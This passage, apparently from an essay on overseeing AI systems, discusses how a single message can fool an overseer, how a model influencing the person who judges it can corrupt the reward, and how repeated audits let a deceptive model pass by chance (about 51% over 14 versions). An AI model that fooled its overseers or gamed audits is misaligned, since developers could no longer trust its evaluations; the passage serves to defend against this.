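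This approach is limited by the overseer's foresight, and a single message can still fool the overseer. The overseer should also be someone other than the user, because Bob's example shows that one step is enough to corrupt the reward when the person being influenced does the judging.

Developers could then reserve delayed approval for audits. However, repeatedly revising a model until it passes is a slow form of training. Suppose a deceptive model has a 5% chance of passing an audit by luck. If a developer tests 14 deceptive versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Developers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how many versions to test, and by giving the chosen version a final audit with new participants and different questions.
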